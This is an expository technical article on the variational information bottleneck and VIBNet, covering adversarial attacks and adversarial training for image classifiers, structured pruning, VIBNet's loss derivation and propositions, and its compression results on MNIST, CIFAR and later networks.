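# The variational information bottleneck as a route to adversarially robust and compressed neural networks

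## Adversarial examples, pruning and the information bottleneck

The variational information bottleneck (VIB) is a method of training neural networks that penalizes the information one layer passes on about the network's input. Training therefore tends to keep what helps predict the right label and discard other detail. A 2018 variant, VIBNet, applies the penalty to each neuron and removes those that end up carrying almost no information. Researchers have since trained VIBNet on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them, in the hope of producing a network that is both small and hard to fool.

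Nearly all of the experiments use small image classifiers, often the same few. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits and is usually paired with LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They are usually paired with VGG-16 (2014) and ResNet-18 (2015), which have 16 and 18 layers of weights. All three networks are convolutional, which means that a layer slides small arrays of weights (filters) across the image, and each filter produces one grid of outputs (a feature map).

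### Attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for an image x that a classifier correctly labels y as any valid image within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to another class. Distance usually means the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel may change by up to ε. Common values of ε, called the perturbation budget, are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

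Such small changes work because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this with a single weighted sum. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so changing each by 8/255 raises the sum by about 96m, although each value changes by only about 3% of its range.

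Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same idea to a whole network:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

L is the training loss and θ is the network's weights. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss, and FGSM moves each pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. On MNIST, an FGSM step with ε = 0.25 raised the error of an undefended network to 89.4%.

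A single step assumes that the loss is close to a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image back inside the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker may restart it several times. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test, using 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST.

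PGD and FGSM are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access, and either queries the network or builds adversarial examples on a different network and hopes that they transfer. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two settings, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless its author names the attack and the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20-step white-box PGD. Its accuracy was 64.2% under a seven-step attack with examples from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the examples came from a copy without any defence.

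Even white-box PGD can flatter a network. Somebody has to choose the step size by hand, and when the network is very confident the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these failures. It bundles four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss;
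- the same self-adjusting PGD, run on a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published models without random components, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while that of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. Several of the large drops came from gradient obfuscation, in which the loss surface misleads gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust.

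### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization trains the network on the perturbed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples, so the examples change as the network does. Training against FGSM takes less compute, but at large perturbation budgets the networks overfitted to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD.

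On MNIST, the resulting network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training, and robust accuracy was 45.8%, as noted above. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed a variant called TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It splits the loss into a term for clean accuracy and a term for stability under attack, with an adjustable weight to balance them.

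These numbers are old, and robustness has since improved, but it still tends to reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which scores entries with AutoAttack at 8/255. Their average accuracy is 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, but an undefended ResNet-18, a far smaller network, has about the same clean accuracy (93.02%). A perfect robust score may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small human study that about 10% of AutoAttack images no longer fit their original label, and that human accuracy on AutoAttack images is around 90%.

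Small networks can be hard to make robust. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in one layer and four in the next, then repeatedly doubled its size. Even small versions became accurate classifiers under ordinary training, but PGD training made the small ones give every image the same label. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

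### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network that is larger than it needs to be. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a search for a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the parameters. The mask may contain at most k ones, chosen to keep the masked network's loss as low as possible. A real network has too many possible masks to try them all, so practical methods approximate the search. Some delete the smallest weights, and others learn a continuous mask by gradient descent and then round it to zeros and ones.

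The savings from pruning depend on what the mask covers. Unstructured pruning removes single weights. If it sets 90% of the 500,000 weights to zero in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, the remaining 50,000 are scattered across the same 1,000-by-500 array. Ordinary processors and libraries multiply such arrays in dense blocks, including the zeros, so the layer takes as much time and memory as before. One can store only the surviving weights, but then each weight's position must be stored too, and irregular memory access cancels much of the saving unless specialized software or a specialized chip supports it.

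Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters. Deleting 250 of the 500 neurons shrinks the array to 1,000 by 250, which any processor handles in about half the time. The next layer shrinks too, because it loses half its inputs. In a convolutional network, halving the filters in two consecutive layers cuts the weights of the later layer to a quarter and halves the number of feature maps the device must hold in memory. However, structured pruning gives coarser control, because removing a filter also removes its useful weights. For the same reason, 90% sparsity in single weights is very different from 90% sparsity in filters, and comparing the two requires care.

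### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For discrete variables, in bits,

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z) \log_2 \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

The mutual information between X and Z is zero when they are independent. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) describe it informally as how well one can predict either variable from the other.

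Suppose the "image" X is a single pixel, black or white with equal probability, and the label Y agrees with it 90% of the time. The two agreeing combinations each have probability 0.45 and the two disagreeing ones 0.05, so the mutual information I(X;Y) sums to 0.531 bits, a little over half of the one bit needed to determine the label.

Now put a representation Z between the pixel and the prediction. The information bottleneck (IB), which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, looks for the Z that minimises

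$$\beta \, I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y)$$

The representation Z should reveal much about the label and little about the input, and β sets the penalty for each bit Z retains about the input. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives closed-form formulas for the one-pixel case, where the best Z is a copy of the pixel, flipped at random some fraction of the time. The table compares three choices of Z, and lower values are better in the last three columns.

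| Representation Z | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the pixel | 1.000 | 0.531 | −0.331 | −0.031 | 0.169 |
| Copy with 10% random flips | 0.531 | 0.320 | −0.214 | −0.054 | 0.052 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is small, the exact copy scores best. At β = 0.5 the noisy copy does better, and at β = 0.7 the best of the three encodings is the one that discards the image entirely. Real networks show the same collapse when β is too large. Some papers multiply I(Z;Y) by the trade-off parameter instead, so a large value means little compression, and comparing settings across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

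The probabilities in these formulas are unknown for real images. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) therefore replaced both information terms with bounds that a network can optimise by gradient descent. These bounds are the "variational" part of VIB. Researchers still use the original objective as a starting point for defences, as in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026).

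### Fewer bits and fewer units

In this literature, "compression" can mean either that Z holds fewer bits about X, as in information theory, or that the network has fewer neurons, filters or weights, as in engineering. The two meanings are easily confused.

The MNIST network of Alemi and colleagues shows that compressing the input is different from shrinking the network. Its bottleneck layer had 256 units, each carrying a noisy value, and the best results came when the whole layer held roughly 10 to 100 bits about the image. This is heavy compression, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels. But raising β only added noise; it removed no units, and the network had about 2.4 million weights at every value of β. Conversely, a layer cut down to two units could in principle pass on as much information as those 256 noisy ones, because two noiseless 32-bit outputs can carry up to 64 bits.

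The information penalty can reduce the number of units only if it drives the information through particular units to zero, so that an engineer can delete them without changing the output. VIBNet is designed to do this, unlike the plain bottleneck.

### Why a bottleneck might resist attacks, and the gap in the argument

A bottleneck may improve robustness because adversarial changes consist of small details unrelated to what the picture shows, and a bottleneck discards such details before they can affect the classification. Alemi and colleagues attribute this effect to noise. Each image maps to a spread of possible codes rather than a single point, so a small, idiosyncratic change has trouble getting through. *InfoAT* (2022) offers some support, reporting that smaller perturbations can fool a network on images whose representations share more information with the input. However, this is a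 correlation across images and does not show that lowering the information would protect them.

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, constructed a problem where an information bottleneck should make a classifier robust. The sign of one feature always gives the label, and its magnitude ranges up to 10. A second feature has the right sign only 90% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeds 1. An ideal bottleneck needs only one bit, the sign of the first feature, and an attacker usually has to make a large change to flip that sign. But the VIB classifier they trained used both features, and shifting the second by 1 was enough to attack it. They listed several possible causes, including the approximate objective and the training algorithm, but did not settle on one.

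More fundamentally, even perfect training would not guarantee robustness, because mutual information is an average over the data, while an attack is a worst case within ε of one image. An example that Zhang and colleagues used for a different purpose shows this. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The ideal bottleneck representation is the label itself. It carries one bit about x and one bit about the label, and no representation scores better for any β between 0 and 1. A classifier that uses it makes no mistakes on clean data, but every x lies within ε of a stripe with the opposite label, so an attacker always succeeds. The representation contains no irrelevant detail to exploit, and the attack works by flipping the one bit the classifier needs.

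The IB objective does not include the budget ε, and Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) show in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* that it cannot account for an attacker's reach. Squeezing the input along one direction by a factor of 100 leaves the mutual information unchanged, but an attacker with the same budget can now move the input 100 times as far along that direction, relative to the data. They therefore added a separate penalty on how sensitive the representation is to small changes in the input. They also proved that low sensitivity forces I(Z;X) to be low, so robustness in their sense implies compression. The hopeful argument needs the converse, which the stripes show can fail.

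Zhu and colleagues pointed out that this sensitivity penalty is itself an average, and worked instead with worst-case mutual information, the lowest value that I(X;Z) can take after an attacker has shifted the inputs within the budget. For ten equally common classes, any classifier built on Z has an error under attack of at least 1 − (w + 1)/log₂10, where w is that worst-case value in bits. If w is 1, the error is at least about 40%, so a bottleneck that is too tight rules out robustness.

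Goodfellow's group found the same difference between average and worst case at the pixel level in 2014. Training on images with random noise of the same size as the attack left FGSM errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as for an undefended network, while training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise mostly cancels out because it has no particular direction, whereas an attacker's changes all push the same way. Adversarial training includes the maximisation that the bottleneck objective lacks, and Korshunova and colleagues called combining the two a promising direction.

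## How a variational information bottleneck removes neurons

Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, designed VIBNet to make networks smaller. In a footnote, they describe Alemi and colleagues' earlier use of a variational bottleneck against adversarial attacks as unrelated to their own purpose. The earlier method applied a bottleneck to a single layer, whereas VIBNet applies one to every hidden layer and learns how tight it should be for each neuron.

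### The energy of a layer and its two bounds

Call the image h₀ and the outputs of the hidden layers h₁ to h_L. Each layer computes its output only from the output of the layer before it, so information about the image can get lost along the way but cannot come back. For layer i, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \gamma_i \, I(h_i; h_{i-1}) - I(h_i; y)$$

This is the bottleneck objective from the previous section, with h_i as the representation and the previous layer's output as the input. The coefficient γ_i replaces β, so a larger γ_i means more compression. Training minimises the sum of this objective over all layers.

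As in the plain VIB, a computable bound replaces each of the two terms.

The first bound uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The mutual information I(h_i; h_{i−1}) equals the average KL divergence between p(h_i | h_{i−1}), the layer's output for one particular input, and p(h_i), the unknown distribution of its outputs over all images. If a simpler distribution q(h_i) takes the place of p(h_i), the average can only grow:

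$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(h_i|h_{i-1}) \,\|\, q(h_i)\right)\right] = I(h_i;h_{i-1}) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p(h_i)\,\|\,q(h_i)\right) \ge I(h_i;h_{i-1})$$

The left side is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information, so reducing it limits how much information the layer can pass on. The bound is looser when q fits poorly.

The second bound is on the mutual information between h_i and the label y. I(h_i; y) is at least H(y) + E[log q(y | h_i)], where H(y) is the entropy of the labels and q is any estimate of the label probabilities. Training can ignore H(y) because it is constant for a given dataset. The remaining layers of the network compute the estimate, taking h_i as input and outputting a probability for each label. Because those layers contain noise, q(y | h_i) is an average over that noise. Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the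 logarithms) gives a slightly weaker bound that is easy to sample, E[log q(y | h_L)]. Its negative is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier.

Together the two bounds give, up to the constant,

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_i = \gamma_i \, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(h_i|h_{i-1}) \,\|\, q(h_i)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y|h_L)\right] \ge \mathcal{L}_i$$

The cross-entropy term is the same for every layer, so summing over L layers multiplies it by L. Dai and colleagues consider this an advantage because the penalties in a deep network could otherwise add up and outweigh the prediction loss.

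### The noisy gate

An ordinary layer is a deterministic function with continuous outputs, and the mutual information between its input and output is in general infinite. The bottleneck needs noise, and VIBNet introduces it by multiplication:

$$h_i = (\mu_i + \varepsilon_i \odot \sigma_i) \odot f_i(h_{i-1})$$

Here f_i is the ordinary layer, including its weights, batch normalization (which rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread) and activation function. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The noise ε_i is drawn fresh from a standard normal distribution and is unrelated to the attack budget ε. Each neuron, or each filter in a convolutional layer, has its own learned μ and σ.

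When the gate has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0, the layer behaves as usual. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the output varies by about 10% around its usual value, and with μ = 0 it is noise around zero. Because the noise multiplies the signal, the layer cannot reduce the noise's relative effect by making f larger.

For a given input, neuron j's output is Gaussian with mean μf and standard deviation σ|f|. Dai and colleagues also chose a Gaussian for q, with mean zero and a learned variance ξ for each neuron. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, and twice its value here is

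$$\frac{(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,f^2}{\xi} - \log\frac{\sigma^2 f^2}{\xi} - 1$$

The best ξ is the one that makes the average of this expression smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives ξ = (μ² + σ²)·E[f²], which is the neuron's average squared output. With that value the first term averages to 1 and cancels the −1, leaving

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right) + \psi, \qquad \psi = \log \mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[\log f^2]$$

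The variance ξ has dropped out, so nobody needs to store or train it.

The leftover ψ depends on how much the size of f varies across inputs, not on the gate. If |f| is the same for every input, ψ is zero. If f is 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half, ψ is log 5 − ½ log 9, or about 0.51. If f is exactly zero on some share of the inputs, ψ is infinite. This is common because the popular ReLU activation turns every negative value into zero.

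Dai and colleagues left ψ out, for convenience and because compression worked well without it. The loss that VIBNet minimises is then

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = -L\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y|h_L)\right] + \sum_{i,j} \gamma_i \log\left(1+\alpha_{i,j}\right)$$

where α is each neuron's own μ²/σ² and γ_i has absorbed the factor of 2. This is no longer a strict upper bound on the bottleneck energy. The ceiling on the mutual information was log(1 + μ²/σ²) plus ψ, and without ψ the penalty can be lower than the quantity it was supposed to cap. Dai and colleagues say so openly. They describe the information bottleneck as "loose inspiration" for the loss and then defend the loss on other grounds.

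Omitting ψ seems harmless for compression in practice. In *A Variational Information Bottleneck Based Method to Compress Sequential Networks*, Srivastava, Dutta and colleagues (2020) derived the same penalty for recurrent networks that process video frame by frame, and reported that removing ψ did not affect their results. The omission matters more for the robustness argument, because a low VIBNet penalty does not guarantee that a layer passes on little information about the image.

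### What the penalty does to weak and strong neurons

The ratio α = μ²/σ² is a signal-to-noise ratio, and the penalty on each neuron is log(1 + α). The table compares how much this penalty falls when α decreases by one unit with how much a penalty proportional to α would fall.

| Change in α | Saving under log(1 + α) | Saving under a proportional charge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 99 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 10 to 9 | 0.095 | 1 |
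| 1 to 0 | 0.693 | 1 |

Lowering a neuron's α from 1 to 0 reduces the penalty about 70 times as much as lowering it from 100 to 99, so concentrating the signal in fewer neurons reduces the total penalty. Two neurons with α = 10 have a total penalty of 4.80, while one neuron with α = 20 and one with α = 0 have a total of 3.04. A penalty proportional to α would be the same in both cases and favor neither arrangement. VIBNet therefore empties some neurons and largely leaves others alone, whereas the plain bottleneck might spread the same reduction evenly over the layer.

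The penalty also affects strong neurons. Halving α from 100 to 50 lowers the penalty by 0.68, almost as much as going from 1 to 0, so training keeps adding noise to every neuron until the damage to the predictions outweighs the reduction in the penalty. As a result, α settles at a high value for neurons the classifier relies on and keeps falling toward 0 for useless ones.

The usual alternative is an ℓ1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of, for example, the factors μ that scale each neuron. It pushes every μ toward zero equally hard, whatever its size, so a penalty strong enough to remove useless neurons also shrinks the useful ones. Halving μ and doubling the weights that read from the neuron can also reduce the penalty without changing the network's output. This rescaling doesn't work against VIBNet, because halving μ and σ together leaves α unchanged, and halving μ alone makes the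 neuron's output noisier relative to its signal. The ideal penalty for pruning would be ℓ0, which counts the neurons still in use, but minimising it exactly means searching through a combinatorial number of local minima.

Dai and colleagues argue that VIBNet moves between these two penalties by itself. They approximated the prediction loss near a solution by a quadratic function, chose the best σ for each μ, and looked at the penalty on μ that remained. Its shape depends on ω = γ/a, where a is the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the gate moves. In units of γ, their formula gives these charges:

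| ω | Raising \|μ\| from 0 to 1 | Raising \|μ\| from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (sharply curved loss) | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 (flat loss) | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In the first row, most of the penalty comes from switching the neuron on at all, as with ℓ0. In the second row, the penalty rises almost linearly, as with ℓ1. The gentler penalty avoids forcing an early decision about which neurons to keep when the loss is flat. If the loss is sharply curved, the data constrain the solution more tightly, so a harsher penalty is less likely to lead to a poor one. However, this argument uses a local quadratic approximation of the loss, which may hold only over a short distance in a deep network.

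### Three propositions and their conditions

Having given up the strict bound, Dai and colleagues proved three results about the loss itself.

By Proposition 1, a neuron that carries no information about the previous layer must have an α of zero at any minimum of the loss. Such a neuron's f is constant, so its average contribution to the next layer is fixed, and the next layer's bias (the fixed offset added to each neuron's sum) could supply it instead. Moving the constant into the bias and setting μ to zero leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the penalty, so a point with μ above zero cannot be a minimum. Every neuron with α above zero at a minimum therefore carries some information about the previous layer.

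Deleting a neuron safely depends on the converse, which requires a further condition. By itself, α = 0 guarantees only that the neuron's information is at most ψ. With μ = 0 and σ above zero, the neuron still outputs noise whose size, σ|f|, reveals something about f. The further condition is that, near the minimum, more noise in this neuron always makes the predictions worse. Since the penalty is zero for every σ when μ = 0, reducing σ then improves the predictions without raising the penalty, so at the minimum the neuron outputs a constant zero. Dai and colleagues expect this condition to hold widely, since noise usually hurts predictions, but they can prove it only in special cases, such as a log-likelihood that is quadratic in the activations.

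Proposition 2 covers a neuron that holds information the next layer does not use. If all the next layer's weights on a neuron are zero, then α is zero at any minimum, because the prediction loss does not depend on that neuron's gate and only the penalty acts on it.

Proposition 3 limits how many neurons survive when the weights are fixed and the prediction loss is replaced by an upper bound that is quadratic in the gate values, with curvature described by a matrix A. Such a bound exists if, for example, the gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate. Any local minimum of the resulting problem has at most rank(A) + 1 gates with nonzero μ. In a network with 1,000 gates and a matrix of rank 300, at most 301 gates stay open. If A has full rank, the limit is no lower than the total number of gates. Dai and colleagues expect A to have low rank in oversized networks, whose loss has long flat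 valleys. Even then, the result describes minima of the problem with the bound, not of the loss that training minimises.

All three propositions concern information about the training data. If a neuron helps classify clean images, its α stays above zero even if an attacker can exploit it, which is why the adversarial version trains the gates on adversarial examples.

### From noisy training to a fixed small network

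Training works like ordinary backpropagation, except that each pass draws new noise for every gate and updates μ and σ along with the weights. In *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization*, Lemaire, Achkar and Jodoin (2018) obtained starting values of μ close to 1 and log σ close to −9 from VIBNet's inventors. Every neuron therefore begins almost noiseless, with a penalty of about 18, and the noise grows during training.

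γ is the only setting to tune. Dai and colleagues used the same value in every layer of a small fully connected network. For VGG-16, they divided γ by the side length of each layer's feature maps, which makes the penalty per filter lightest near the input. The accompanying code, *VIBNet* (Dai, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), has a separate command for each VGG-16 experiment. These commands use penalty strengths between 0.00001 and 0.00003 and 300 passes through the training data.

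Stochastic training never brings α to exactly zero, so pruning removes every neuron whose α is below a threshold after training. Dai and colleagues used a single threshold throughout and found that its exact value hardly mattered, because the α values of useful and useless neurons were usually far apart. The smaller network can then be fine-tuned, but most of their reported results omit this step.

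At test time, each gate uses its mean instead of a noisy sample, so the layer computes μ ⊙ f(h_{i−1}) and the same image always gives the same output. Sampling would require extra computation, and a fixed network is easier to deploy. Srivastava and colleagues note that their masks need not be stored, since a smaller standard recurrent network can replace the masked one.

The deployed VIBNet has no noise, which affects its robustness in two ways. Alemi and colleagues credited the noise with blocking small changes to the image, so any resistance to attack must now come from the network's weights and from which neurons survived. The limit on information also applied only to the noisy network, so the surviving neurons can again transmit fine detail about the image.

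Dai and colleagues checked whether information falls during training. In a small network for MNIST, they estimated the mutual information between the image and the first hidden layer, using a standard estimator based on distances between samples. The estimate kept rising for an ordinary network, but for VIBNet it rose during the first several passes, while the network learned to classify, and then dropped markedly as pruning began. They report similar behaviour in other layers and networks.

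### Compression on MNIST and CIFAR

In their 2018 experiments, Dai and colleagues measured test error and three kinds of saving: the share of weights left, the number of multiplications needed to classify one image, and the share of memory for feature maps. They took the figures for rival methods from published papers and chose γ so that VIBNet's error roughly matched the best of them, which allows the methods to be compared by size.

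LeNet-300-100 is a fully connected network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs. VIBNet put gates on the inputs as well as the neurons, and kept 97 pixels, 71 neurons in the first hidden layer and 33 in the second. This left 9,560 of the 266,200 weights, or 3.59%, with a test error of 1.6%. A smoothed ℓ0 penalty tuned layer by layer gave the next smallest network, with 10.01% of the weights and 1.8% error. Without that tuning, the ℓ0 method had a lower error than VIBNet, 1.4%, but kept 26.02% of the weights.

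LeNet-5-Caffe has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. VIBNet kept 0.83% of its weights and 15.55% of its feature-map memory, needed 0.094 million multiplications per image, and had a 1.0% error rate. One version of Bayesian Compression, a 2017 method that places a sparsity-promoting prior on groups of weights, kept fewer weights (0.64%) at the same error rate but needed 0.153 million multiplications and 22.80% of the memory. Two other methods reached 0.9% error with larger networks. On 10,000 test images, a difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to ten images and may well be due to chance.

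Results for VGG-16 on CIFAR were harder to compare because the competing methods had been tested with different versions of the network and training data. The Bayesian Compression tests narrowed the fully connected layers from 4,096 to 512 neurons. The tests of filter pruning and Structured Bayesian Pruning also removed one of those layers and used randomly cropped and flipped training images. The tests of Network Slimming, which uses an ℓ1 penalty, replaced two fully connected layers with three convolutional ones. Dai and colleagues therefore trained VIBNet separately under each protocol, starting from a pretrained network each time. Errors in brackets were measured after fine-tuning.

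| Protocol | Method | Error (%) | Weights kept (%) | Multiplications (millions) | Memory kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | Bayesian Compression, Jeffreys prior | 8.6 | 6.57 | 141.5 | 81.68 |
| | Bayesian Compression, horseshoe prior | 9.0 | 5.40 | 121.9 | 74.82 |
| | VIBNet | 8.8 (8.5) | 5.30 | 70.63 | 49.57 |
| CIFAR-10, second | Filter pruning | 6.6 | 35.99 | 206.3 | 83.97 |
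| | Structured Bayesian Pruning | 7.5 | 7.01 | 136.0 | 80.72 |
| | The same with a rescaled penalty | 9.0 | 5.78 | 99.20 | 66.46 |
| | VIBNet | 6.5 (6.1) | 5.45 | 86.82 | 57.86 |
| CIFAR-10, third | Network Slimming, one round | 6.2 | 11.50 | 195.5 | – |
| | Network Slimming, best round | 5.9 | 8.60 | 147.0 | – |
| | VIBNet | 6.2 (5.8) | 5.79 | 116.0 | 59.60 |
| CIFAR-100, first | Runtime Neural Pruning | 38.0 | – | 160 | – |
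| | VIBNet | 37.6 (37.4) | 22.75 | 133.6 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-100, second | Network Slimming, one round | 26.5 | 24.90 | 250.5 | – |
| | Network Slimming, best round | 26.0 | 20.80 | 214.8 | – |
| | VIBNet | 25.9 (25.7) | 15.08 | 203.1 | 73.80 |

VIBNet produced the smallest network in every group. On CIFAR-10, before fine-tuning, Bayesian Compression with the Jeffreys prior had slightly lower error than VIBNet (8.6% against 8.8%), as did the best round of Network Slimming (5.9% against 6.2%). After fine-tuning, VIBNet had the lower error in both comparisons, by 0.1 percentage points. The table has one figure per method and no measure of spread, and with 10,000 test images an error rate near 6% has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. The differences in error are therefore too small to rank the methods reliably, though the savings in computation are large enough to hold despite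 this uncertainty.

On CIFAR-10, VIBNet kept only about 5% of VGG-16's weights but 50 to 60% of its memory use. Most of the weights are in the later layers, where feature maps are small, while the large maps near the input take up most of the memory. The lighter penalty on those early layers probably widens the gap. On a small device, the pruned network would need about half the working memory, a much smaller saving than the roughly 20-fold reduction in weights.

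### Tests by others, and later work

Lemaire and colleagues, who ran VIBNet on larger networks while developing a rival method, judged it less favourably. They objected that it gives no direct control over the final network size, so they had to find γ by trial and error for each target size. Their method lets the user set a limit on feature-map memory and makes the penalty grow without bound as the network approaches that limit. It also trains the pruned network to imitate the unpruned one, a technique called knowledge distillation.

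Lemaire and colleagues compared VIBNet with their own method on CIFAR-10. They used a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with extra filters per layer, which scored 90.90% without pruning. VIBNet matched this (90.97%) when it cut memory 2.3-fold. At a 15.2-fold cut its accuracy fell to 87.95%, while their method reached 91.62% at 15.8-fold. Removing distillation lowered their method's accuracy by only 0.40 points, so distillation does not explain the difference. At that size VIBNet cut operations 196-fold, compared with 69-fold for their method. But when they set the limit on operations, their method kept 90.10% accuracy at a 256-fold cut.

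VIBNet did worse on TinyImageNet, which has small pictures from a wider range of classes. When both methods halved the memory, VIBNet scored 44.45% and removing filters at random scored 48.25%. The set-up may partly explain this result. Lemaire and colleagues started from random weights on both datasets and trained VIBNet on CIFAR for 130 passes, whereas the inventors' VGG-16 code starts from a pretrained network and trains for 300. Lemaire's team also had more reason to tune their own method well than to tune VIBNet. VIBNet's lead on VGG-16 does not necessarily carry over to other networks.

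VIBNet's lead did not last, even on VGG-16. *Leveraging Filter Correlations for Deep Model Compression* (2018) used the second CIFAR-10 protocol from the table, where the full network needs 313.7 million operations. It cut this to 61.6 million with 6.77% error, while VIBNet needed 86.82 million with 6.5% error. Progress since then has been slower than one might expect. *One-Cycle Structured Pruning via Stability-Driven Subnetwork Search* (2025) reports 93.88% accuracy with 26.01% of the operations left, which it describes as the highest accuracy for a similar pruning rate. VIBNet's fine-tuned network from 2018 had 93.9% accuracy with about 28% of the operations left.

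Such comparisons are rough because papers still use different versions of VGG-16. *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) calls the architecture "notorious for non-comparability among works". The paper reports that about 98.5% of the weights could be removed without significantly changing accuracy, but its method removes individual weights, not filters.

The bottleneck is still used for pruning. *Enhanced Structured Lasso Pruning with Class-wise Information* (2025) combines it with penalties on groups of weights, chosen using statistics for each class, and *Towards Efficient VLMs* (2025) applies it to models that process both images and text. Srivastava and colleagues applied VIBNet's gate and penalty, almost unchanged, to recurrent networks that recognise human actions in video. Combined with a group penalty on the weights, this method gave over 70 times more compression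 than the nearest competitor on one dataset, at comparable accuracy.

In *VTrans*, Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal (2024) did the same for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They put gates on the embeddings (the vectors that represent words), attention heads, hidden units and whole layers, and deleted every unit whose log α fell below a threshold. To fix the problem Lemaire and colleagues had raised, they added a term that penalises any departure from a target size, and they also used distillation. Their method shrank BERT, a 2018 language model, from 109 to 28 million parameters, and its average score on eight language tasks fell from 84.8 to 81.0. The best competing pruning method they tested at that size scored 76.7.

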